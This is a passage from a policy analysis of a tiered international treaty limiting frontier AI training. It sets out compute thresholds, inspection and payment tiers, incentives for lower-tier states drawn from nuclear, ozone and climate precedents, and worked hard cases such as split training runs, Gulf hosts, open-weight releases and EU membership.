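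| Middle | A quarterly register of chips at each site; 14 days' notice of transfers; cloud companies' records of large customers | Three inspectors for four weeks a year; short-notice visits; an audit of the national regulator | €1.1 million per state |
| Top | A continuously updated register; advance notice of each large training run; worldwide training totals from the developer's home state | Four resident inspectors at each giant site; seals and, once ready, chip meters; model tests by national institutes, with foreign inspectors checking a sample | €19 million per giant site |

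## What the lower tiers receive in return

A lower-tier state that joins such a treaty would count its chips every year, hand over records from its power grid and admit inspectors to show that it isn't doing something only a few countries can do. Some governments would accept this because the treaty also restrains states they fear, or because the burden on them is so small. Others would want money or technology. A few would sign mainly to keep something they already have, such as permission to import chips. Drafters need to know which reason applies to which state, because offering a training fund won't persuade a government that wants a vote.

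### The nuclear exchange

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, parties that had no nuclear weapons by the 1967 cut-off agreed not to acquire them in return for two promises. Article IV recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits those with the technology to share equipment, materials and knowledge, with particular regard for developing countries. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

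Many governments say that the nuclear powers have delivered too little of both. The International Atomic Energy Agency's technical cooperation fund, which pays for things like radiotherapy and crop research, depends on voluntary contributions. Its annual target is somewhat under €100 million, about half of what the agency spends on verification. Exporting countries also restrict sales of uranium enrichment equipment, which can make either reactor fuel or bomb material. Iran has long argued that Article IV protects its right to enrich. States can also get much of the benefit without joining, as India and Pakistan have with their nuclear power stations.

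The disarmament record is more mixed than the complaint suggests. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 now. But most of the cuts came from agreements between Washington and Moscow, and the last treaty limiting their arsenals expired in February 2026. In 2017, largely out of frustration with Article VI, 122 governments voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

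The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, which gave the parties without nuclear weapons a chance to press for more in 1995, when the members had to decide whether to extend it. The members made it permanent, partly in return for a promise to complete a nuclear test ban by 1996. Negotiators finished the test ban on time, but it has never entered into force. An AI treaty that comes up for renewal every five years would give its lower-tier parties a regular chance to ask whether the others have kept their promises.

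Defenders of the nuclear exchange point out that nearly everyone joined anyway. Only four UN members (India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan) have never been parties. This shows that states found the terms acceptable, but not that reactors and disarmament talks were the reason. South Korea ratified in 1975 under heavy American pressure. Germany and Japan had American protection. Argentina and Brazil, long suspicious of each other, set up mutual inspections in 1991 and joined the treaty later that decade. For many members, the main benefit was probably that their neighbours would not build a bomb either.

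### How the ozone fund pays

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund is a better model for delivering help because it pays for a defined cost. Richer parties have contributed roughly $5 billion since 1991 and agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. The fund has supported more than 8,000 projects in over 140 countries.

The fund covers a developing country's "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying with the protocol. In simplified form,

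grant = cost of new equipment + extra running costs for an agreed period − savings.

If a refrigerator factory spends $2 million on new machinery and $300,000 on more expensive chemicals, and saves $100,000 on electricity, the grant is $2.2 million. If owners in developed countries hold part of the factory, the fund reduces the grant in proportion to their share. An AI fund would need the same rule, or it could pay for security guards at an American company's data centre in a poor country.

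Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on the executive committee of the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can make decisions alone. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after the donors had agreed to pay.

Developing countries met their 2010 deadline for ending nearly all CFC production. The worst failure came afterwards, when emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, began rising in about 2012. Scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, where the fund had paid to close CFC plants. Emissions fell after the discovery became public. The closures had been real, but someone still had to check for new plants.

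### Help as a condition

Article 4(7) of the UN climate convention makes a political link between help and action by stating that how far developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on" whether developed countries provide finance and technology. It adds that economic development and ending poverty are developing countries' overriding priorities.

Article 4(7) does not specify how much help is enough or who decides. In 2009, developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020. By the OECD's count, they reached $83 billion in 2020 and passed the target only in 2022. A developing country could fairly cite the shortfall as a reason for doing less, but the article does not set how much less, so both sides can keep blaming each other indefinitely.

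The Montreal Protocol contains a similar link and sets out a procedure for using it. A developing country that cannot comply because the promised money or technology has not arrived may notify the secretariat. At their next meeting, the parties decide what to do. Until then, they cannot start non-compliance proceedings against that country.

An AI treaty could excuse lower-tier states from duties that cost money, such as setting up a national regulator, when donors pay late. It should not excuse them from the ban on dangerous training or from admitting inspectors, since either exemption could endanger countries that had paid on time. The treaty could instead suspend late donors' votes on the budget.

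### Chips for certified states

The most developed AI offer rewards compliance with access to chips. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, described a "Secure Chips Agreement" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An international agency would set standards for national regulation of frontier AI and check whether each state met them. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not. A state could start buying again once it complied.

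Belfield would build the system in four phases.

| Phase | What members do | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its transfers | Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would be enough to start |
| 2 | Keep a chain of custody and audit it at random | The last recorded holder answers for a missing chip |
| 3 | Require security features on new chips | A chip could prove roughly where it is, or stop working without regular approval |
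| 4 | Withhold chips from states outside the agency's system | Access becomes a reason to regulate |

The plan needs few participants because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, which are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. By comparison, each nuclear item that exporting countries control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. The controls would also cover very few goods, since advanced AI chips are well under 1% of all high-end chips. Because each generation of chips goes out of date so fast, a government can't stockpile enough to ignore the agreement for long.

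Whether this is a benefit or a threat depends on what a state could buy without it.

| State | Without the agreement | If it joins and qualifies | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Faces export controls | Gains a route to more advanced chips | Stays under controls |
| United Arab Emirates | Imports many chips under American licences | Keeps importing | Loses its supply |
| A poor state with no large data centre | Can't afford many | May buy chips it still can't afford | Loses little for now |

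So the same agreement would be an offer to China, a threat to the United Arab Emirates and nearly irrelevant to the poor state. Belfield accepts that large importers such as the Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it, and that critics could call it an unfair divide like the nuclear one. He also expects the agency would probably start with American allies and leave China out. In that case, China would not receive the offer that would do the most to make the plan a bargain rather than a blockade.

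Only some of the plan's other assumptions have held up. In 2024 Belfield described smuggling as relatively small, but Epoch AI's middle estimate is now that about a third of China's AI compute was smuggled in. The World Internet Conference report argues that export controls have not stopped AI from spreading and have made countries less willing to cooperate on safety. Its Beijing publisher has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but a government that has lost access to chips may well be less willing to open its data centres. Huawei's small output, however, suggests that replacing foreign chips is as hard as Belfield thought.

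The third phase creates a problem for the states that do join. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for "locked-in" access for developing countries, according to Tanner and colleagues. Access is not locked in if a chip stops working when a foreign authority withholds approval. If a hospital system in Ghana ran on such chips, Ghana's government would want a guarantee that nobody could switch them off over an unrelated trade dispute. The treaty could require a finding by the technical body before any shutdown, and limit shutdowns to chips involved in a forbidden training run.

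### Money and computing time

Poor states need benefits they can use without first buying a data centre. Stauffacher's ICT4Peace proposal addresses this need by including pathways to AI access in the same bargain as its binding core. Belfield reports two French ideas from before the 2025 Paris summit: a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. The UN Secretary-General has reported to the General Assembly on voluntary ways to finance AI capacity-building, and in February 2026 he asked for a global fund of $3 billion.

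That would be about three times the ozone fund's current three-year budget, but it would not go far if the UN spent it on hardware. At the illustrative price of $25,000 per chip, $3 billion buys 120,000 H100s, fewer than one average giant data centre contains. They would also be out of date within a few years. A treaty could instead reserve a share of the world's computing power, which would grow as the total grew. One per cent of Stanford's estimate is 171,000 H100-equivalents, or

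171,000 / 150 = 1,140

for each of 150 lower-tier states.

Even this gift would conflict with the strictest proposals. In 100 days, 1,140 H100s could complete a training run of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the level at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would ban training. Giving cloud time instead of chips would avoid the problem, because the provider could supply it for permitted uses and keep a record. A recipient would have less control than if it owned the chips, but it wouldn't have to find the electricity or the engineers to run them.

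Voluntary funding is a weakness in all these plans. A state's duty to admit inspectors would be permanent, while the money for its regulator would depend on what donors gave each year. Compulsory contributions, as in the ozone fund, would make the exchange more equal.

### China's organisation and its rivals

China is already offering access without asking for restraint. The first 29 countries signed the agreement for its World AI Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026 (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026), and by November the organisation had 38 founding members. Chinese lawmakers voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026), making China the first member to do so (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). The agreement enters into force after three ratifications.

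Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, analysed the organisation's founding text. Any state can apply, without a test of its AI capability or regulation. Members would cooperate on training people, build open-source projects, coordinate technical standards, and use a platform that matches countries needing AI services with suppliers. The organisation covers only civilian AI. The only specific duty Magliveras identifies is to pay an annual contribution. A member that leaves must give a year's notice and pay what it owes.

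That bill is a differentiated obligation. The organisation's council will base each member's share on its contribution class in the Universal Postal Union, which has ten classes plus one for the least developed countries, and may also consider the member's ability to pay. Nothing else in Magliveras's account varies with a state's capabilities. China doesn't have to provide any set amount of chips or training, and no member has to limit what its developers build.

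The voting rules treat members equally. The council tries for consensus and otherwise decides by two-thirds of the members present and voting, so China has no veto. With 38 members, a quorum would be 26, and if all 26 voted, 18 could carry a decision. China's influence would come from supplying most of the technology. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, notes that most members have limited technical abilities and leaves open whether they will adopt Chinese-led standards.

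The United States has its own offer, Pax Silica, which Tanner and colleagues describe as an initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026. It plans grants of $1 million to $50 million for a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with Panama's ports. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation. It also signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, as did Kenya and South Africa, two other members of the Chinese organisation.

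These governments evidently see no contradiction between seeking AI from China and asking for controls on the most powerful models. But a state that can get training from Shanghai for a membership fee won't accept inspectors in return for the same training. The treaty has to offer it something neither organisation does, and the obvious candidate is a binding limit on American and Chinese developers.

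### What governments asked for in September 2026

Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first in the consultations before the UN's AI dialogue in July, while most other groups put safety first. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects UN speeches from two months later, which show that developing countries want quite different things from one another.

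Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his government took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He feared that a few countries or companies would control access. Dar had signed the agreement for China's organisation in July, so Pakistan was already looking for another supplier.

Two speakers asked mainly for material help. DR Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, backed a proposed capacity-building fund and said the digital divide must not become an "intelligence divide". She connected AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt, which comes mostly from her country. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, wanted technology transfer, training and affordable access.

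Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that every state should have had the chance to shape the rules on AI because AI will affect them all. South Africa's foreign minister made a similar demand for Africa. Money would not satisfy either demand, and a two-member council like the one in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would clearly not satisfy Mottley's.

India and Nigeria were more worried about losing their freedom to develop AI. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to build its own models and decide how to deploy them. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said his country would not surrender its technological future "to paranoia", although he acknowledged that AI could be used in war. Nigeria's government would probably be harder to persuade with safety arguments, while India would look closely at the level of the training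 ceiling and whether it applied equally to the United States.

### Does a tiered treaty pull up the ladder?

In the nineteenth century, the German economist Friedrich List accused Britain of growing rich behind trade barriers and then preaching free trade to everyone else. He compared this to climbing a ladder and kicking it away. Dar's warning about gatekeeping is a version of the same charge.

It fits a nuclear-style treaty very well. If the United States and China could train above a ceiling and nobody else could, the others would fall further behind each year and still be exposed to whatever the two leaders built. The charge is much weaker against a ceiling that binds everyone. A fixed ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would even help latecomers catch up, because better algorithms let them do more under it each year. At a threefold annual improvement, a run of that size in four years' time would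 match one that takes

10^26 × 3^4 = 8.1 × 10^27 FLOP

today.

The objection regains some force if the ceiling falls as algorithms improve, as it must if the treaty is to hold capability down. Although the ban would apply equally to everyone, a latecomer could then never train a model as strong as the best ones from before the treaty, while the leaders would still have theirs. The fairest remedy is to share access to those older models, at cost, for as long as their owners are allowed to run them.

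Against this, lower-tier states may gain more than the leaders from limits on frontier training, since they share the danger and get little of the profit. Suppose a limit reduces the yearly chance of a disaster by q, the disaster would cost a state L, and the limit costs it B a year in lost benefits. The state gains if

q × L > B.

In an invented example, a country produces $100 billion a year, would lose a full year's output in the disaster, and gives up $200 million a year under the limit. It gains if the limit cuts the yearly risk of disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. A leading state that produces $30 trillion a year and gives up $300 billion of it needs a cut of more than one percentage point, assuming it would also lose a year's output. The smaller state needs only a fifth of the risk reduction because the limit takes a smaller share of its output.

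The argument fails if the risk is tiny, as Shettima might say, or if AI would do far more for poor countries than the example assumes. It also fails if the leaders are exempt, because q would then be close to zero. A lower-tier government should therefore care more about whether the ceiling binds Washington and Beijing than about the size of the training fund.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

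The nuclear exchange worked as well as it did partly because governments owned what they promised. In 1968 the American government owned the plants that enriched uranium for export. Today OpenAI or Anthropic would have to provide access to the models, and Nvidia would have to provide the chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* lists the role of private companies as one reason to doubt the comparison. A government that promised access on a company's behalf would have to require the company by law to provide it, or pay the company to do so.

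Peaceful and dangerous uses are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. A country can run a power reactor on imported fuel without being able to make a bomb. But the same AI model can find flaws in a hospital's software for engineers to fix or for criminals to exploit. Suppliers would therefore have to control how people used a model after providing it, and a recipient might reasonably see that as supervision rather than a gift.

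Nuclear power was also easy to do without. Most countries in the Non-Proliferation Treaty have never built a reactor and get their electricity in other ways. A government that expects AI to change its schools, farms and army will value promised access much more, and be angrier if that access is not provided.

### Models that anyone can download

Published model weights make access to closed models a weaker incentive. Epoch AI found that the best published models lag the best closed ones by four months, so a promise of access often provides only a short head start, plus whatever support comes with it. A ministry in Lusaka that can download a capable model has little reason to accept inspections in exchange for access to a slightly better one.

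A lower-tier state that downloads a model's published weights still needs chips to run it. Twenty H100s might serve a research group, but not a national health service. Computing time and trained staff are therefore more valuable to offer than access to models, at least while developers keep publishing strong weights.

Treaty controls on publishing dangerous model weights have to bind every state, but they would fall hardest on countries that rely on free models. Those countries would lose some models they now get without signing anything. China's organisation, which promises an open-source ecosystem, could easily exploit their complaint.

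The parties could limit the loss by letting developers publish the weights of safe models. For each model whose weights the treaty kept private, they could require the developer to offer lower-tier states supervised access at the cost of running the model. The access should start on the same day as the restriction. If it came later, those governments would have given up free models for another promise, and the history of Article VI would give them good reason to refuse.

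## A sample tier schedule tested on hard cases

Negotiators who agree on every principle of a tiered AI treaty could still disagree over the first draft with numbers in it. The schedule below is an invented example of such a draft. No government or organisation has proposed it, and real negotiators would change most of the figures.

### The common core

Every party would have these duties from the day the treaty took effect for it. Most of them require nothing of a state until someone tries to train or publish a large model there.

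| Clause | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | No training run above 10^27 FLOP, and no training of a system its developer could not control, whatever its size | One exempt site could cause the harm, and no number anticipates every method |
| Licence | A run above 10^26 FLOP needs licences from both the host state and the home state; both must report any work above 10^25 FLOP on a single model in advance. For models trained mainly on biological data, licensing starts at 10^23 FLOP | As with chemical plants, reporting starts at a tenth of the level for the stricter duty |
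| Adding up | The home state counts all training of one model, at every site and in every round, as one run. It remains the home state for three years after a company moves its headquarters | Developers could otherwise split runs or change nationality |
| Weights | A model must pass a safety test before its developer publishes the weights, if training took more than 10^24 FLOP or copied a licensed model | Nobody can recall published weights |
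| Incidents | Report serious incidents within 72 hours | One government's silence can leave the others unprepared |
| Trade | Parties sell AI chips only to other parties, and license runs only on parties' territory | Staying out has to cost something |
| Adjustment | All the compute figures, including the tier lines, fall threefold a year unless two-thirds of the parties vote otherwise | Developers keep needing less compute for the same capability |

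These numbers are lenient. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares existing proposals, in which bans start anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP and licensing or monitoring starts anywhere from 10^22 to 10^25.

### The three tiers

| | Lower | Middle | Top | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry test: H100-equivalents on territory | Under 30,000 | 30,000 to 299,999 | 300,000 or more | Inspectors can count chips, and ownership can change overnight |
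| Added duties | Count chips yearly; list electricity connections above 5 MW | Register chips at each site every quarter; run a licensing authority | Keep the register continuously; run a licensing authority; pay for safety research; let foreign inspectors repeat some model tests | The most capable states can do the most |
| Start date | First count within a year | Register within 120 days; licensing authority within a year | Register, licensing authority and inspectors within 120 days | Ministries need time, but no large run may start before the law is ready |
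| Inspection | Two inspectors for four days every two years | Three inspectors for four weeks a year | Four resident inspectors at each giant site | Sites that could finish a dangerous run soonest need the closest watch |
| Pays each year | Nothing | €70 per H100-equivalent | €70 per H100-equivalent, and 1% of computing time | Voluntary funds fall short |
| Receives | The cost of its regulator, a share of the reserved computing time, and supervised access at cost to models whose weights the treaty keeps private | Training for officials and the same access to models | A council seat | Poor states need benefits they can use without a data centre |
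| Moves up | When new chips take it past 30,000 | When new chips take it past 300,000 | Not applicable | A vote would invite delay |

The tier lines follow from the training limits. By the method used earlier, 30,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 97 days, and 300,000 could reach 10^27 in the same time. The annual charge comes from dividing the estimated inspection cost of nearly €1.2 billion by Stanford's count of 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

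A state would move down only after two years below 80% of the line. States outside the top tier would together elect as many council members as the top tier has, and decisions would need a majority in each group, as in the ozone fund. The same count would determine inspections, payments and seats.

The adjustment clause has a drawback. If a state's compute grows 3.3-fold a year while the tier line falls threefold, the state gains on the line by a factor of

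3.3 × 3 ≈ 10

every year. A state with 3,000 chips today would be in the middle tier in about 12 months. The treaty body should therefore send trainers when a state reaches a tenth of the line, because waiting until it reached a fifth would leave only about eight months. The middle line itself would be down to 10,000 H100-equivalents after the first year. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about that size, or 10 megawatts, so inspectors would soon depend mostly on sales records. Parties might well vote to slow the adjustment, and they would then be accepting more capable models in return for fewer inspections.

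### Hosts, movers and split runs

Suppose a Gulf state has 400,000 H100-equivalents, nearly all of them in data centres owned by American companies, and only a dozen officials who understand what happens inside. Ownership doesn't affect the entry test, so the state falls in the top tier. Its government would probably object that it is only a landlord, but it controls the electricity and physical access, and the chips would still be there if the companies sold the data centres. The state would owe €28 million a year, roughly 0.3% of what the chips cost at $25,000 each, and could recover the money from the owners.

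Under the licence clause, the United States would license the developer and count its training, while the host would stop any run that lacked a licence. The treaty body could lend inspectors to the dozen officials, but the host's duty would stay the same, as it did for developing states in the seabed case. The council seat is awkward because the host would get the same vote as China for housing computers that others own, and China would suspect that the United States controlled that vote.

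Suppose an American company wants to train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in a lower-tier state that has 5,000 chips, hoping to avoid scrutiny. To finish in 97 days it would need about 60,000 H100s, and their arrival would move the state into the middle tier. Even before then, the licence clause would require the company to get an American licence, which the run needs wherever it takes place, and a local one, which the state can't issue until it has a licensing law. The company might still go there for cheap power. If it moved its headquarters too, the United States would share the home state's duties for three more years. That should give the new home state enough time to build a regulator, though a determined company could wait until the three years were over.

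A developer might instead divide a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP equally among sites in three states. Each site would perform 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is too little to need a licence on its own. Under the adding-up clause, the three parts count as one run, and the home state must license it. Each part also exceeds the reporting level of 10^25 FLOP, so the three host states would have to report them, and the treaty body could match those reports even if the home state said nothing. To keep every part below the reporting level, the developer would have to use at least 13 sites without anyone linking them.

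*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, counts distant chips as a single cluster if their owner has networked them "to perform workloads together". That helps inspectors find sites that work at the same time. The adding-up clause would also cover a developer that trained a model in one country in the spring and continued training it in another in the autumn.

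### An open-weight release

A 20-person company in a lower-tier state trains a highly capable model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and wants to publish the weights. This size is realistic, since the institute's draft estimates about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, both of which anyone can download. The run is too small for the reporting rule, so the case falls under the weights clause. The company must submit the model for testing before publication, and if its government has no testers, the treaty body supplies them. An agency's silence should never count as permission to publish, even though some drafts treat it as approval of a training run, because an objection would be useless once the weights are public.

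The sample schedule is weakest here. If the company simply publishes the weights, its government can fine it and the treaty body can warn other states about the model's abilities, but the weights stay public. A developer that used 9 × 10^23 FLOP without copying a licensed model would not have to undergo a test. If compute requirements fall threefold a year, then in about 18 months it will take less than 10^24 FLOP to reproduce the company's model. The test level falls too, but by then many universities and start-ups will be above it. Testing them all would need far more evaluators than governments have now, and the parties would have to accept either long waits or tests that miss problems.

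### A disputed promotion

A lower-tier state declares 24,000 H100-equivalents, but sales records and satellite images suggest 45,000, with a credible range from 20,000 to 80,000. Under the rule on moving up, the state provisionally enters the middle tier within days. An independent panel may review the estimate but not the consequences. If inspectors visit and find 24,000 chips, the state moves back down and recovers its payments. If the state refuses the visit, the treaty body uses the highest credible figure, and the state stays in the middle tier and owes €5.6 million a year. That charge should be high enough to make most governments admit inspectors, though not one with something serious to hide.

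Such disputes would be common. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller and unknown owners. Even a small share of those 3.36 million chips could move several countries up a tier.

The deadlines could come from *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published by If Anyone Builds It. Under it, a government has 36 hours to acknowledge another party's concern and five days to answer it. If a majority of the council approves a challenge inspection, the government must admit inspectors within 24 hours. The draft limits these inspections to 20 a year in any party's territory. Twenty would cover every large site in most countries but only some of those in the United States, so a tiered treaty should set the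 limit per site.

### A capable state that stays outside

No clause binds a state that never joined, and the trade clause can only slow its progress. The state could no longer buy AI chips from parties, and their companies could not train large models there. But it would keep the chips it had, and with compute requirements falling threefold each year, those chips could do the work of nine times as many after two years. The institute's drafters expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest actor would catch up in a couple of years. Trade restrictions would therefore do little more than give parties time to persuade the state to join.

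Both drafts would also let a party sabotage or bomb another state's AI hardware, as a last resort or sooner in an emergency, if it had credible evidence of work on superintelligence. The other parties would agree not to treat the attack as a provocation. The threat might deter a reckless government, but an attack based on a misread satellite image might start a war, particularly if the target had nuclear weapons. The website draft provides for review by the council but does not require it before an attack. The sample schedule leaves the use of force to the UN Charter. It lets the outsider join at any time, in the tier determined by its chips, with every duty of that tier and no exemption like the one India obtained from nuclear exporters.

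If the outsider is the United States or China, none of this would be enough. The treaty should not enter into force without both.

### The European Union: one party or 27?

A regional organisation can join a treaty if the text allows it and if its members have given it power over the subject. The UN climate convention admits any "regional economic integration organization", which in practice means the EU. The EU must declare which matters it handles and which its members handle. It casts as many votes as it has members in the treaty, but only if none of them votes separately. The EU and a member might each blame the other for a breach, so under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, any party may ask which of them is responsible. If the EU and the member don't answer in reasonable time, or contradict each other, both are liable.

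Two environmental treaties let members meet their limits jointly, but on different terms.

| | Kyoto Protocol | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act jointly | Any group of Annex I parties | Members of a regional organisation, if all of them and the organisation are parties |
| What they may combine | Greenhouse gas emissions | Consumption of the listed chemicals, but not production |
| Test | The group's total stays within its combined limit | The group's total stays within its combined limit |
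| If the group fails | Each state answers for the share it notified in advance, in the EU's case together with the EU | The protocol does not divide the total into national shares |

Joint limits suited the EU because goods cross its internal borders freely. A figure for Belgium's refrigerant consumption would mean little if the cylinders had gone on to France. AI chips also move freely inside the single market, and customers in one member state can rent chips located in another.

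Suppose the EU has 600,000 H100-equivalents and no member has more than 200,000. If the treaty counts each member separately, none reaches the top tier, although a developer could rent chips in several of them and use them together for training. If it counts the EU as a bloc, every member is in the top tier, including any that has no data centre.

The treaty should treat the EU as a single party when setting its tier, payment and council seat, and send inspectors where the chips are. A member with no large sites would get only the occasional visit that a lower-tier state receives. The European Commission already supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, so it could do much of the home state's work. Members would still have to join the treaty in their own right, because defence remains largely national and the AI Act does not cover military systems. France might resist, since a single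 EU seat would replace any seat it hoped to win for itself.

Nuclear inspection offers a precedent for sharing the work. Euratom, the EU's nuclear body, has its own inspectors, and the International Atomic Energy Agency works alongside them but draws its own conclusions.

Other groups would ask for the same treatment. The treaty should grant it only to an organisation whose law binds its members and which can stop a training run, so that a loose association of states could not combine its members' numbers. Even a group that qualified could not combine training ceilings, because the ceiling applies to each run. If the parties later capped installed compute, EU members could share that cap as they shared their Kyoto target. The Kyoto Protocol fixed the group's membership for the commitment period, so the ten countries that joined the EU in 2004 did not change its 8% cut. Under the AI treaty,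 a new member's chips should count toward the group's total from the day it joins, and a departing member should enter its own tier on the day it leaves.

### How other model treaties divide states

The website draft gives every party the same duties, but its inspectors would treat clusters differently according to how likely they are to run AI and how sensitive they are for national security. All parties would pay on a scale derived from UN contributions and have one vote each in a general conference. A 15-member council would have ten elected members and five designated seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Britain, France and Russia would therefore be guaranteed seats because of the outcome of the Second World War, while Japan and the Gulf states would have to stand for election.

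MIRI's November 2025 version shifted both power and costs to the United States and China, with other states joining later. Its *Summary* (2026) describes a path that starts with a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two governments would then open secure channels and warn each other of major training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits and jointly test methods of verification. This is a more believable start than a conference of 193 states. But the two governments would have fixed the terms by the time Kenya or Brazil joined, and a seat at an early review conference would be a small concession that made those terms easier to accept.

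Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, propose a framework convention with firm duties where states already agree, such as bans on certain systems, and a list of further protocols to negotiate by set dates. States could then sort themselves into tiers by choosing which protocols to join. Villalobos and Maas warn that some states might ratify the vague parent treaty and refuse the protocols that give it content. Protocols can also take effect late. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the climate convention, though the Montreal Protocol took effect only four months after its parent convention. The sample schedule puts all three tiers in the main treaty so that a state can't accept the benefits of one tier and wait a decade to accept its duties. ICT4Peace (2026) takes the same view of benefits and suggests that they include pooled regional computing and help with adapting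 open models, both of which would suit states too small to use a national allocation well.

Two articles in the online journal Just Security focus on the leading powers. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* argues that governments can constrain development and deployment in ways that others can verify and independently audit. If they are right, the two most important parties have reason to accept a common ceiling without an extra reward. Gulf hosts and lower-tier states have different interests, and the payments, grace periods and seats in a tier schedule are mostly for them.

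### Signs that a tier system is failing

A review conference could look for these every year:

- Several states stay within 10% of a tier line for more than a year, always on the lower side.
- Inspectors arrive more than four months after the chips, which is long enough to build a new data centre.
- Factory sales exceed the chips in all the registers by 30,000 H100-equivalents or more, enough for an unlicensed run. On current figures the treaty would fail this test on its first day.
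- The middle-tier line falls below the smallest site that inspectors can find.
- The parties grant every postponement that a government requests.
- Top-tier states deliver their money or computing time late two years in a row.
- Developers move their headquarters to states that have never refused a licence.
- Anyone can download a model as capable as the ones that need a licence to train.
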